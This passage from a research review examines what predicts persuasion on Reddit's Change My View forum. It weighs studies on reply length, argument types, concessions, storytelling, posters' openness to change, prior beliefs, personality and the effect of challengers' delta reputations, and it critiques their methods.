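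None of these figures adjusts for length, though, and picking the longer reply predicts the winner about as well as the best trait does. Nineteen of the 29 traits separated winners from losers, and winners scored higher on all nineteen. This is what would happen if longer replies had room for more of everything and the model's scores rose with the amount. The order of the traits is more informative than the percentages, because extra length should help vivid phrasing as well as evidence. But the gaps between traits are only a few points, and each figure has a margin of error of about three and a half points.

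The results fit the view that winning replies tend to contain more that is new to the poster, but they don't rule out that length or links also persuade separately, as cues.

### Which part of the post a reply answers

Overlap measures ignore where in the post the shared words come from. A reply that shares eight words with the poster's main reason gets the same score as one that shares eight words with an aside. Tan and colleagues also compared meanings using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. These measures could predict winners by themselves but didn't improve predictions when combined with the overlap features.

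*Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) was an early attempt to work out which parts of an opinion are open to attack. Its program turned each sentence of the post and the comment into a list of numbers, and weighted each sentence in the post by how vulnerable it seemed. It learned these weights from which comments had won deltas, without labels showing which sentences were vulnerable. The program then compared each sentence in the post with every sentence in the comment, kept the strongest signals for each sentence in the post, and combined them so that vulnerable sentences counted for more.

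The researchers tested the program on comments the poster had answered, about 7% of which had won. Combined with word counts, the program reached an AUC of 72.0%, compared with 70.9% for a simple model using word counts alone. Without the vulnerability weights, the score fell to 69.5%. The advantage disappeared on subjects the program hadn't been trained on, where it scored 69.4% and the word-count model scored 69.6%.

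Adding the 2016 overlap measures made no significant difference to the simple model and didn't help the program. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the task was different. The researchers hadn't paired winning comments with similar losing ones, and many of the comments came late in an exchange, when the challenger was no longer responding directly to the original post.

To check whether the weights meant anything, the researchers took 30 posts with one successful and one unsuccessful comment each. An annotator who didn't know which comments had succeeded marked the two sentences in the post that each comment mainly addressed. The sentences addressed by successful comments had higher weights on average. But the program had mostly learned to ignore punctuation, bullet points and sentences like "can you cmv?", which is much simpler than recognising a weak argument.

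Jo, Bang and colleagues (2020) considered weights of this kind too hard to interpret, and in *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* they looked at what challengers quoted instead. Reddit users often copy a sentence from the post and reply to it underneath, which shows what they are attacking. In threads from 2014 to 2019, successful challengers were 1.5 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to quote specific sentences. Tan and colleagues had found no benefit from quoting in root replies, but they compared each winner with a similar loser. The 2020 study compared all successful challengers with all unsuccessful ones, so its result may partly reflect reply length, since longer replies have more room for quotations.

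Jo and colleagues also read 156 attacks to see what challengers thought was wrong with the sentence they were attacking. The most common objection, in 19% of cases, was that the sentence was true but didn't support the poster's main claim. In another 18%, the objection was that it overlooked cases pointing to the opposite judgement, and in 17% that it had exceptions. Challengers called the sentence false in only 12% of cases, so most weren't contradicting the poster's facts. Pointing out a missing case or an exception usually means mentioning something the poster hadn't, which may be one reason why winning replies contain so many new words. The count doesn't show which objections worked best, since it combines successful and unsuccessful attacks.

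More powerful ways of representing text have hardly improved on the 2016 features. Arnaudo and colleagues trained a model on 3,411 of the original pairs, using embeddings that represent each exchange as 3,072 numbers. It picked the winner in 64.9% of the 800 test pairs. That is about one percentage point more than with the 2016 features, a difference well within the margin of error.

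## Which kinds of argument win

Two replies can use much the same words and still argue in different ways. One challenger may describe a personal experience, while another questions a definition or cites a statistic. To compare these approaches, researchers first have to sort replies by kind. Some read the replies themselves, some train programs on hand-labelled examples, and some use language models. Which kinds of argument they find most successful depends partly on how they define the categories.

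### Six patterns of argument

Na and DeDeo didn't choose their categories in advance. They began with dictionary lists of words that express doubt or certainty, such as "likely" and "clearly", and added two-word phrases built on them, such as "factually true". They then measured how strongly each pair of terms goes together:

linkage = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) and P(b) are the chances of drawing each term from a random text, and P(a, b) is the chance of drawing both from the same text. Linkage is 0 if the terms occur together as often as chance would predict, and 2 if they do so four times as often. A clustering program grouped the strongly linked terms and determined the number of groups automatically. After adding more reasoning-related words, Na and DeDeo had 1,506 terms in six groups. They named each group by looking at its phrases and at comments that used those phrases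 heavily.

| Pattern | Typical phrases | Share of comments | Success rate against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | 14.4% | −19.4% |
| Definitions and clarity | "defined as", "distinction between" | 12.8% | −18.5% |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | 11.2% | −20.2% |
| Causation and examples | "mainly because", "certain contexts" | 15.8% | +23.0% |
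| Induction and probability | "more likely", "average person" | 16.1% | +15.4% |
| Personal and anecdotal | "personal anecdote", "never felt" | 29.6% | +19.7% |

The average success rate was only 1.35%, so these percentages describe small absolute differences. About 1.7% of comments dominated by causes and examples won a delta, compared with 1.1% of those dominated by deduction. The paper's abstract ranks personal experience first and disputes about relevance last, but the full results put causation slightly ahead of personal experience and deduction slightly behind relevance. Na and DeDeo also describe relevance arguments as 42% less likely to succeed than causal ones. That figure is the difference in percentage points between −19.4% for relevance and +23.0% for causation, and the actual reduction is about 34%.

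The ranking was fairly stable when Na and DeDeo compared comments on the same topic. Disputes about relevance did worse than average in threads on race, war, food and schools. Deduction did badly almost everywhere except in threads about morality and human existence, where it was close to average. Arguments from probability had no clear advantage in discussions of race or morality. Na and DeDeo suggest this may be because people there dislike stereotypes about what is "likely".

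Holding the topic constant doesn't remove every problem, because some phrases also tend to appear at a particular stage of a conversation. "Never said" usually appears in a complaint about being misread, so it turns up in exchanges that are already going badly. "Clarifying question" is a typical phrase in the definitions group, and a challenger who has only asked a question hasn't yet given the poster a reason to concede. Definitional arguments can win, as one did in the thread about massive companies and local businesses.

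The personal group also includes comments that use first-person phrasing without giving personal evidence. One winning comment in the group recalled learning how levers and spinning work from playground rides. Another said that an issue "feels far more important to me" and then made general claims about how connected people are, with no anecdote.

Onlookers had similar preferences. Personal and causal comments received more upvotes than average, but arguments from probability did not, even though they won more deltas. On LessWrong, a discussion site associated with the "rationalist" community, personal comments were again the most popular and arguments from probability scored well below average.

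### Why repeat winners argue impersonally

Even if personal arguments do well, Na and DeDeo found that the most successful challengers used relatively few of them. They calculated how each person's writing was divided among the six patterns, for the 22,493 people with at least twenty comments. The main difference between people, accounting for 67% of the variation, was how personally they argued. Another 13% came from how concretely they argued, meaning how much they favored causes, examples and probabilities over relevance, certainty and definitions. People who were impersonal and concrete won deltas 32% more often than average, while people who were personal and abstract won them 28% less often.

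These two groups differ in both how concrete and how personal their arguments are, so concreteness may explain much of the gap between them. Concrete arguments also did well in the comparison of single comments. Only the advantage of impersonal arguments needs a separate explanation. Na and DeDeo's explanation is that a personal argument can often work, but people who win reliably tend to argue in other ways.

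An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Anna and Ben each write 1,000 comments. Anna mentions her own life only when it's relevant, in 200 comments, which win 8 deltas, and her other 800 win 12. Ben mentions his in 800 comments, which win 10 deltas, and his other 200 win 1. Across both writers, personal comments succeed 1.8% of the time and the rest 1.3%, yet Anna, who writes fewer personal comments, wins 20 deltas to Ben's 11. Personal stories help both of them, but Anna is better at arguing and more selective about when to tell one.

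This pattern may also arise because of where people comment. Many people with twenty comments wrote some of them under their own posts, defending their opinions. Such comments are likely to be personal and to dispute the relevance of others' points, and they almost never win deltas.

Other researchers have found the same tendency with different measures. In *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) used a program to detect stories and found that highly persuasive users tell fewer of them. The top persuaders in Papakonstantinou and Horne's comparison cited more outside evidence and wrote less informally than the others. They also appealed to morality more often, so an impersonal style can still include moral appeals.

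### Evidence in moral disputes

Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, asked whether evidence works as well in arguments about moral and social questions as in others. They sorted 500 of the forum's top threads by hand into moral or social topics, such as "U.S. military spending is unnecessarily large", and other topics, such as a post calling thank-you cards a waste of money. A second coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, sorted a quarter of the threads again and agreed on 88.8% of them. Priniski and Horne measured evidence by counting links and statistical terms such as "data" and "%".

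They report that people cite considerably more evidence in moral threads but change their minds at about the same rate. However, these are totals for whole threads. They estimate that moral threads had about 30% more comments and 28% more links, so the number of links per comment was nearly the same. Statistical language hardly increased, so there was less of it per comment. The similar number of deltas also came from more comments, so the share of comments that won one was roughly a third lower. Moral views do seem harder to change, but people don't appear to respond by citing evidence more often.

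Threads with more comments containing links also had more deltas, after adjusting for the number of comments. This doesn't show that those comments won the deltas, because a thread full of links may have attracted careful people. But Priniski and Horne also estimated that, in the non-moral threads, about 14% of the comments that won deltas contained a link, compared with about 6% of all comments. This agrees with the result for links in the matched pairs.

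Priniski and Horne counted links and statistics as evidence, a narrow definition that would leave out personal experience. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Monti and colleagues, 2022) summarises a hand-labelled study from 2021 in which people on CMV often supported their arguments with personal experience, even when they claimed to be experts.

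### Social functions

In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) classified comments by their social function, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing conflict. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach agreement through shared knowledge, mutual trust and accord. Their data covered 46,046 posts on social and political questions and about 3.7 million comments, of which 38,165 had won deltas. Programs trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences detected nine functions fairly accurately, with an average AUC of 0.84.

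Winning comments had 119% higher odds of conveying knowledge than losing ones, 80% higher odds of conveying similarity, such as a shared opinion or experience, and 65% higher odds of conveying trust. Comments with none of the functions were about 77% less likely to win than comments with at least one. Comments that praised the poster were less likely to win, probably because people who praise a view often agree with it.

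The method was more likely to find a function in a long comment, because a comment counted as having a function if any one of its sentences scored highly enough. If each sentence had a 20% chance of triggering at least one label, a two-sentence comment would have a 36% chance of receiving a label and a twelve-sentence comment a 93% chance. Many of the comments with no function may just have been short. Monti and colleagues report that the associations remained statistically significant after they adjusted for length, but with 3.7 million comments even a tiny association can be statistically significant.

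The labels also cover more than their names imply. The program doesn't identify who trusts whom. It gave a high trust score to a sentence describing troublemakers as "a tiny minority compared to the reasonable majority", which expresses confidence in the public, not trust between challenger and poster. The best statistical model included all the social functions, the tone of the comment and the participants' political groups, but scored only 0.023 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. That was still more than twice the score of the same model without the social functions.

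Monti and colleagues also tested whether the best reply depends on the kind of post. When a post appealed to power, such as what the law could compel people to do, a reply that also appealed to power was 22% more likely to win than chance would predict, and a reply that conveyed knowledge was 12% less likely. For five of the functions, it helped if the reply served the same function as the post. This may be because a matching reply addresses what the poster cares about. If someone argues that compulsory voting would make people take an interest in politics, a reply about what compulsion can achieve addresses that argument more directly than general facts about elections.

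### Judgements, reasons and feelings

Human readers can make finer distinctions than these programs, but on far fewer threads. In *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017) studied 78 threads, half of which had ended in a delta. In each thread, the poster argued with only one challenger. Students with training in linguistics or language processing marked the claims and the premises (the reasons given for a claim). Paid online workers then sorted the premises by Aristotle's three means of persuasion: logos (reasoning and facts), pathos (feelings) and ethos (the speaker's credibility). They sorted the claims into agreements, disagreements, interpretations, and rational or emotional evaluations.

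Rational evaluations, such as "his political program is very solid", made up 9% of winning challengers' statements and 14% of losing challengers'. Hidey and colleagues suggest that such judgements depend on standards the poster may not share. A challenger who calls networking discriminatory, for instance, won't convince someone who thinks social skills are part of the job. Interpretations, which explain or predict something, seemed more common in winning threads, especially when facts supported them.

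Winners also combined logos and pathos in the same premise more often (23% against 17%). One challenger, for example, argued that a patriot could still choose to help a country in worse shape than their own, which is both a logical point about what patriotism means and an appeal to sympathy. Ethos appeared in only 3% of sentences, too few to say much about it.

The labels for premises were more reliable than those for claims. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the workers' majority choice agreed with an expert at 0.73 for types of premise but only 0.46 for types of claim. The most common confusion was between interpretations and rational evaluations, and Hidey and colleagues' explanation depends on that distinction. Their significance tests also treated each statement as separate evidence, although statements by the same challenger to the same poster are hardly independent.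 With 39 winning and 39 losing threads, a few people who wrote a lot could produce a gap of five or six points.

### Conceding a point

The same threads contain some evidence that beginning with agreement helps persuade people. Hidey and colleagues found fewer messages that began this way in losing exchanges, but the result rests on very few cases, because only about 14 of the 278 messages (5%) opened with agreement.

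Musi and colleagues had more evidence for their finding that concessions were about equally common in winning and losing replies. They counted passages in which a challenger accepts a point before a contrasting "but", "though", "however" or "while", as in "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides". An expert labelled about 1,000 passages and found 99 concessions in winning replies and 130 in losing ones. Online workers labelled two more samples and found 78 in winning replies and 101 in losing ones in the first sample, and 85 and 83 in the second. The losing replies in the collection contained about a third more uses of "but", so the expert's figures are about what would be expected if concessions made no difference.

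Musi and colleagues think that conceding a point has lost its persuasive force on CMV because everyone is expected to be charitable there. A poster who often reads "I see your point, but" may treat it as a formality. The researchers also trained a program to find concessions in the rest of the data, and it found more in winning replies than in losing ones (1,112 against 795). They don't consider these counts reliable, with good reason, since the workers judged only 38% of the passages it marked in the final test to be concessions.

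*Change My View?* (2026) reports the opposite, with conceding as the best strategy. It uses data from 3,051 of the 2016 threads. A language model described the strategies in each reply in a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. The model grouped the phrases, the researchers revised the groups, and the model relabelled each reply using the final ten. A positive coefficient means a delta is more likely. Conceding and compromising had a coefficient of +0.86, building empathy +0.39, logical reasoning and evidence −0.16, challenging assumptions −0.37 and deflecting −0.48.

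These numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers had a language model read part of each thread and forecast whether a delta would follow, and their statistical model lets a strategy's effect vary with that forecast. A single coefficient therefore doesn't give the strategy's effect in a typical thread. The forecasts were also poor, scoring slightly worse than a simple reference forecast even after adjustment. The statistical model includes interactions between each strategy and the forecast but none between strategies, so it can't show whether conceding a point and then giving evidence works better than doing either alone, although the researchers write of "rhetorical synergy".

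The labels had only limited human oversight, and the researchers warn that a reply may have counted as logical just because it mentioned logic. They also acknowledge a risk of circularity, because language models produced both the forecasts and the labels. If a model associates politeness with persuasion, that association could affect both.

Even if the labels are accurate, the two results on conceding may be compatible. Musi and colleagues counted one sentence pattern, while the 2026 category includes compromises and common ground. A challenger who proposes a milder version of the poster's view lets the poster change part of it and keep the rest, which is enough for a delta. This would also fit Arnaudo and colleagues' finding that winning replies more often limit their claims. But the 2026 comparison ran across threads, while Musi and colleagues compared replies to the same posts. Challengers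 may concede more to friendly posters, who may be readier to change their minds anyway.

### Stories

*ARGUS* (2026) deals with storytelling, which overlaps with personal argument but also includes stories about other people. Nabhani and colleagues had seven students label 620 posts and comments from threads that seemed rich in stories. Agreement on what counted as a story was only fair, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One group of students was stricter than the other, and agreement was higher within each group (0.50 and 0.61). The researchers therefore trained their program on the spread of opinions about each text instead of a single yes or no. It matched the majority's label on 88% of the 124 texts kept for testing.

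They then applied the program to 963,253 comments. After adjusting for length and for who wrote the post and the comment, they found that comments scoring one standard deviation higher on storytelling had 1.57 times the odds of winning. This would raise a 1% chance of winning to a little under 1.6%. Two ordinary ingredients of a story had much smaller odds ratios, 1.03 for characters who act and 1.06 for events in sequence. Curiosity, meaning that the text mentions past events but leaves the reader wanting missing details, had an odds ratio of 1.82.

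The direction of the result for surprise changed with the form of the label. When the researchers scored surprise by degree, more surprise was associated with failure (0.89), but when they recorded it as present or absent, its presence was associated with success (1.51). They conclude that a yes-or-no label hides a decline in success at high levels of surprise. Alternatively, the program's scores for surprise and curiosity may rise and fall together. The model then couldn't separate their effects well, and small changes in the labels could reverse the direction of an association.

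The main result also conflicts with *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, in which several of the same researchers had found no consistent link between stories and success a year earlier. *ARGUS* attributes the difference partly to the older program's simple definition of a story. But its own yes-or-no version gave an odds ratio of 1.86, so scoring by degree can't be the whole reason. *ARGUS* trained its program on threads where 43% of the labelled texts contained a story, then applied it to a forum where the median comment is 59 words long. Most losing comments scored close to zero. The program may partly be separating developed arguments from brief remarks, and a simple adjustment for length might not remove that difference.

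### Findings that hold across categories

The most consistent finding is that arguments with concrete material do better. Causes and examples did best among Na and DeDeo's patterns, knowledge did best among the social functions, and the winning arguments in Priniski and Horne's threads had more links. Arnaudo and colleagues' scores for concrete illustration and outside evidence fit this pattern. Because the methods have different weaknesses, one bad set of labels is less likely to explain the agreement. However, length could account for much of it, and the data overlap because Hidey, Musi, Arnaudo and the two 2026 teams in this section all took their threads from the 2016 collection.

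Studies agree less strongly that dismissing what the poster has said works badly. Disputing relevance, deflecting and challenging assumptions all had poor results, but the successful comments in *Attentive Interaction Model* usually challenged the poster's reasoning and offered an alternative. A label for "challenging" doesn't record whether the challenger offered one.

The findings about logic depend heavily on how each study defines its categories. Deduction did badly in Na and DeDeo's study and so did logical reasoning in *Change My View?*, but the two categories have little in common. Deduction consists of phrases like "can't prove" and "objectively true", which often belong to arguments about whether anything can be settled. Logical reasoning includes data, statistics and analogies, while quoting sources falls under credibility, which had no clear effect. Monti and colleagues quote a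 comment saying that door levers fail more often over time because they need springs, and count it as knowledge, their most successful category. Na and DeDeo's method might class it as causation or probability, both of which did well, and the 2026 labels would probably make it logical reasoning, which did slightly worse than average. The coefficient for logical reasoning was only just significant (p = 0.029), and with ten strategies tested at once, one result that strong could easily occur by chance.

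## Whose views give way and whose arguments are believed

In active threads, about 70% of posters concede to nobody. Some of them may hold views that no argument on the forum would change. Challengers who win may succeed partly because of a good reputation. Neither possibility depends on how a reply is worded or what kind of argument it makes, so researchers have also studied the people on each side.

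### Predicting who will concede

Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the original post alone whether the poster would concede by awarding a delta. They call a view malleable if the poster conceded and resistant if not. In a pilot, annotators shown one post of each kind picked the malleable one half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then trained models on 10,743 posts and tested them on another 1,529. Every post had at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster, so a view wouldn't count as resistant just because nobody had tried hard to change it. They also dropped any post containing the word "changed", in case the poster had added a note after conceding.

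The model's headline AUC was 0.54, so given one malleable and one resistant post, it would rank the malleable one higher 54% of the time. Using it to choose which posts to answer would hardly be worth a challenger's trouble. If 30% of posters concede and the challenger uses the model to sort posts into a more promising half and a less promising half, roughly 32% of posters in the more promising half would concede, compared with 28% in the other.

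Malleable posts used "I" and "me" more than resistant ones, and "we" and "us" less. Their wording was calmer and more cheerful, and scored higher on how much control a word expresses ("completion" scores high and "earthquake" low). They also had more comparatives, paragraphs, bullet points and bold text, and "help" and "please" were typical of them. Resistant posts had more superlatives and more absolute words, such as "anyone", "ever", "nothing" and "wrong".

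Tan and colleagues connect the pronouns to research on self-affirmation, in which people with a secure sense of self are more willing to give up a belief. Saying "I" may affirm the self, while "we" may spread responsibility for the view across a group. But they mention earlier research in which people with more open personalities used "I" less, so the psychological research doesn't clearly predict the result.

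The subject of the post may be a simpler explanation. People naturally write "I" about what they eat or read, and "we" about what a country should do. Tan and colleagues sorted posts by topic and found that views on food and books were among the most malleable, and views on government among the most resistant. Matched pairs hold the subject constant for replies but can't for posts, because every post states a different view. Adding topics to the model didn't improve its predictions, but subject could still be the explanation, since the pronouns may already carry much of the same information.

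A score of 0.54 means that the wording of a post reveals little about how persuadable the poster is, but posters may still differ. The million debates that Manzoor analyzed offer some evidence that they do. Each post drew an average of 11.2 responses from challengers, and 3.5% of responses won. If every response had the same chance, the number of wins per post would have a standard deviation of about 0.76, even allowing for some posts drawing far more responses than others. The actual figure was 0.9. The chance per response would have to vary between posts by two or three percentage points around its average to produce that difference. This is a rough calculation, and some of the variation could come from strong challengers gathering in the same threads or from posters giving several deltas for one change of mind. Still, it suggests that some posts are several times easier to win than others,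 for reasons that the model could barely detect.

### What readers already believe

Debate.org is more useful than CMV for studying the role of prior beliefs. CMV posters give reasons for one opinion but needn't mention their other beliefs, whereas Debate.org voters could fill in a profile with their political and religious ideology and their positions on issues such as abortion, as *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), Durmus and Cardie used these profiles to compare the effects of debaters' language and readers' prior beliefs. They found that beliefs connected to political and religious ideology mattered more than language, and argued that studies of persuasive wording should account for them.

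This is good evidence that readers judge the same debate differently, but weaker evidence about why people change their minds, because a religious voter may find the religious debater more convincing without changing their own view. That can't happen in the same way on CMV, where every challenger has to argue against some part of the poster's view. However, *The Moral Debater* (2022) cites a 2020 study by Al Khatib and colleagues in which information about users' beliefs, characteristics and personality also made persuasiveness easier to predict. Prior beliefs matter for judges of AI debates too, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares judges with different beliefs about COVID-19.

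People interpret evidence through background assumptions, so two reasonable people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. *Change My View?* explains that this makes it too simple to treat prior belief as bias and whatever is left over as the real force of the argument. Suppose that two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a policy works, and then read a report concluding that it does. One thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, so this reader's estimate rises to 80%. The other thinks bias makes them right only 40% of the time, so this reader's estimate falls to 40%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. A challenger who wants to persuade the second reader should argue about whether the report is trustworthy, because citing three more like it would lower that reader's estimate further.

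If this is right, an argument's strength depends partly on who reads it, so we can't fully separate the argument's effect from the reader's. The forum data in *Change My View?* don't test this idea directly because they record challengers' strategies but not posters' background assumptions.

### Personality

Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured personality directly, with a ten-question test that scored 637 online workers on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants marked their position on a question, such as whether to allow the death penalty, before and after reading an argument. Some read a balanced summary written by professionals, and others read a short exchange from an online forum that was either factual or emotional. The study collected 5,185 responses.

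People with entrenched views moved by 0.43 points on average, and everyone else by 0.51. The difference was statistically significant but only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The balanced summaries moved people more than the factual or emotional forum exchanges, which did about equally well.

Even these modest results are hard to interpret. Lukin and colleagues counted people as entrenched only if they were within half a point of either end of the scale, and counted everyone else as "neutral", including people with fairly strong opinions. The paper gives the scale as −5 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, so it's unclear how large half a point is. The change scores also seem to count movement in either direction, and nobody answered twice without reading an argument in between, so some of the measured change may come from people not putting a slider back in exactly the same place.

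To test whether personality mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict whether a response would shift strongly towards "yes", shift strongly towards "no" or stay roughly where it was. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Adding all five personality traits raised accuracy from 57% to 58% for the balanced summaries, from 49% to 50% for factual exchanges and from 53% to 56% for emotional ones. The improvement for emotional exchanges was larger on F1, a score that combines how many cases the program finds with how often it is right, which rose from 0.44 to 0.56.

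Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, but this doesn't follow from their prediction results. If a program predicts people's responses better when given their openness, then openness must be related to how they respond, but open people could be either easier or harder to persuade. To settle this, the paper would need to compare how much more open and less open people changed their minds on average, and it reports only how well the program predicted.

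Research on other kinds of influence hasn't produced a consistent picture of who is persuadable. *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence* (2024) summarises earlier studies that linked susceptibility to age and sex when people adopt new products, to personality when they respond to influence strategies, and to political leaning when they encounter misinformation. These outcomes differ from one another, and none is the same as giving up an opinion after hearing objections to it.

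*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in three experiments that scores on a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to who was persuaded. The best predictor in the questionnaire was need for cognition, or how much a person likes to think hard. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested (p = 0.054), though a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant. Expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't make people more resistant. The researchers suggest that being willing to think carefully about an argument may protect people better than knowing the subject.

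The evidence therefore supports prior beliefs better than personality as an explanation of who gives way, but no study here reliably measures how much depends on the listener. The forum's records can't be used to measure it either, because challengers choose which posts to answer. A challenger with a high success rate may argue well or may be good at spotting posters who are ready to concede. An experiment described in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) avoided this problem by assigning arguments to readers at random. More than 400 people wrote arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights. More than 3,000 others rated their own opinions from 0 to 10, read an argument against their position, and rated their opinions again.

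### Separating reputation from ability

A poster can see a challenger's delta total before reading the argument. People with high totals might win more often because the number impresses posters, or because they argue better, as the top persuaders' habit of citing more evidence suggests. A simple comparison of people with high and low totals would count any effect of ability as an effect of the number.

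Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence via Ethos*, tried to estimate the effect of a challenger's delta count itself. They used the same million debates, which involved 143,891 challengers. Across debates, the challenger's median count was one delta, but the mean was 15.9 because a few regulars had very high totals.

Manzoor's 2020 presentation of the work describes a method that compares only challengers who answered the same post. They all faced the same poster and the same view, which removes differences in malleability. The method also adjusts for each challenger's past win rate, the share of earlier debates they had won. Someone with 2 deltas from 50 debates and someone with 40 deltas from 1,000 have the same win rate, but posters see a 2 beside one name and a 40 beside the other.

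But a past win rate is an imperfect measure of present ability. A challenger who has recently improved will have some extra deltas and be more likely to win today, whether or not posters notice the total. To deal with hidden factors like this, the researchers used an instrument, which is something that affects the delta total but has no other connection with whether the challenger wins the current debate. They chose the challenger's average place in line in earlier threads. Latecomers win less often, so someone who had usually entered crowded threads late should have fewer deltas than an equally able person who had usually entered early.

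An invented example shows how this produces an estimate. Take two groups of equally able challengers, one that usually entered threads early and one that usually entered late. The early group now has ten more deltas per person. Both groups enter a new thread at the same point, and the early group wins 4.6% of the time while the late group wins 3.5%. If the groups differ only in their delta totals, then ten deltas are worth 1.1 percentage points. In general:

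effect per delta = difference in success today / difference in delta total

where both differences are between people with earlier and later past positions.

The example assumes that both groups enter the new thread at the same point. But people who replied early before will probably reply early again, which helps them directly, so the researchers adjusted for the challenger's place in the current thread. They also adjusted for the text of the reply, because someone who tends to arrive late may write differently, perhaps because they take more time or borrow from earlier replies. This could affect success without involving the delta total.

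The researchers adjusted for text with a method called double machine learning. They trained neural networks to predict five things from a reply's words and the post it answered: whether the reply won, and the challenger's delta total, past win rate, place in the current thread and average past place. They then applied the networks to debates not used in training and subtracted the predictions from the actual values. The differences were the part of each quantity that the words and the post couldn't explain, and the researchers ran the instrument calculation on these.

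Manzoor and colleagues found that ten additional deltas raise the chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points, or 31% of the forum's 3.5% average. The 2020 presentation gave a slightly lower figure of 0.9 points, or 26%, which is about the same as the benefit of entering a thread 24 places earlier.

### What could break the instrument

The estimate is right only if, after the study's adjustments, past position affects today's result only through the delta total. No statistical test can fully establish this. Past position does predict the delta total very strongly, as an instrument must (the usual test statistic was above 3,300, and researchers often consider 10 enough), but that doesn't show that it has no other effect on the result.

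The assumption could fail because posters are more likely to answer early challengers, so people who usually arrive early get more feedback on their arguments and may learn more from it. Early arrivals may also have more free time and so be quicker to answer a poster's follow-up questions. They would then win more often even if nobody could see their totals. The text adjustment wouldn't necessarily catch either difference. In the 2020 version, the networks received each reply as 4,926 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A representation like this can show that a reply discusses insurance and courts, but not whether its reasoning is sound. The paper's claim that reputation matters "above and beyond the validity, strength, and presentation" of arguments therefore depends on the adjustment capturing qualities that it may miss.

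Adjusting for past win rate creates a less obvious problem. A delta total is roughly the win rate multiplied by the number of past debates, so two people with the same win rate can have different totals only if one has argued more. Once the win rate is held constant, the instrument therefore has to work largely through how often people have argued, and not mainly by giving early arrivals a better record. The estimate then depends on experience having no effect of its own. Manzoor's finding that a thousand more challenges made almost no difference to success supports this assumption, although it also comes from records and not from an experiment.

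### Hiding the delta total

Manzoor et al., in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, avoided most of these assumptions by changing what posters saw. From 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021, with the moderators' consent, they hid the delta totals of a randomly chosen half of 19,965 challengers who had each earned at least one delta. DeltaBot restored a hidden total whenever its owner earned another delta, so they ran a program every minute to remove it. A challenger with a hidden total looked the same as someone who had never earned a delta.

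Overall, hiding the total made no detectable difference. Its effect seemed to depend on how large the total was.

| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | −0.09 points | 0.559 |
| 10–39 | 844 | +1.2 points | 0.010 |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 points | 0.043 |

A high total therefore seemed to help, as the instrument study had found, but a moderate one, such as 15 deltas, seemed to hurt. The reason isn't obvious, but Manzoor et al. suggest that posters see a moderate total as a bad sign. They have some evidence from a program they trained to detect when a poster's reply countered a particular part of the challenger's comment. By its count, posters countered more parts of comments by people with fewer than 40 deltas when the total was visible. However, the program missed over half of such rebuttals in testing, and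 more rebuttals could also mean that posters were taking the challenger more seriously.

The evidence for the three-way split is fairly weak. Manzoor et al. chose the groups after looking at the results, which makes it easier to find differences that are due to chance. After a standard correction for testing three groups, the result for moderate totals would still be significant, but the result for high totals would not.

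The success rates also seem inconsistent. Manzoor et al. report that hiding a moderate total raised success by 1.2 points, or 84%, which implies that these challengers started from about 1.4%. But the same group won 388 of its 6,662 challenges during the experiment, or 5.8%. The most likely explanation is that people who didn't challenge anyone in those ten weeks were counted as having a success rate of zero. If so, part of the measured effect could come from people taking part more or less often when their totals were hidden. The researchers mention the risk that hiding totals would discourage participation. In these averages, a regular who lost interest after losing the badge would look the same as one who had become less persuasive.

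Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that the instrument study's 31% can't apply to every ten deltas. If each ten added 1.1 percentage points, 100 would add 11 points. People with 100 or more deltas won only 6.9% of their challenges during the experiment, compared with 5.8% for people with one to nine. Half of each group had hidden totals, but that can't explain such a large shortfall. Either an extra delta must help much less when someone already has many, or the instrument study's estimate must be too high.

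Reputation is probably unimportant for most challengers, since 95% of those in the experiment had fewer than ten deltas. But the 229 people with 40 or more were very active, winning 28% of the group's deltas while making up about 1% of its members. If high totals do help, reputation could have influenced a substantial share of the forum's concessions.

### Reputation as a shortcut

Manzoor and colleagues think that posters with too much to read use a replier's delta total as a shortcut, which is known as the peripheral route to persuasion. If so, reputation should matter more for long replies. In the 2020 presentation, reputation accounted for 89% of the combined effect of reputation and past win rate when replies were long, and 82% when they were short. Its share was lower among posters who had written long posts (83%, against 90% for short ones), perhaps because they cared more about the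 question.

Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. They are differences in share, not size, so reputation's share could be higher for long replies because past win rate matters less there, even if posters pay no more attention to the total.

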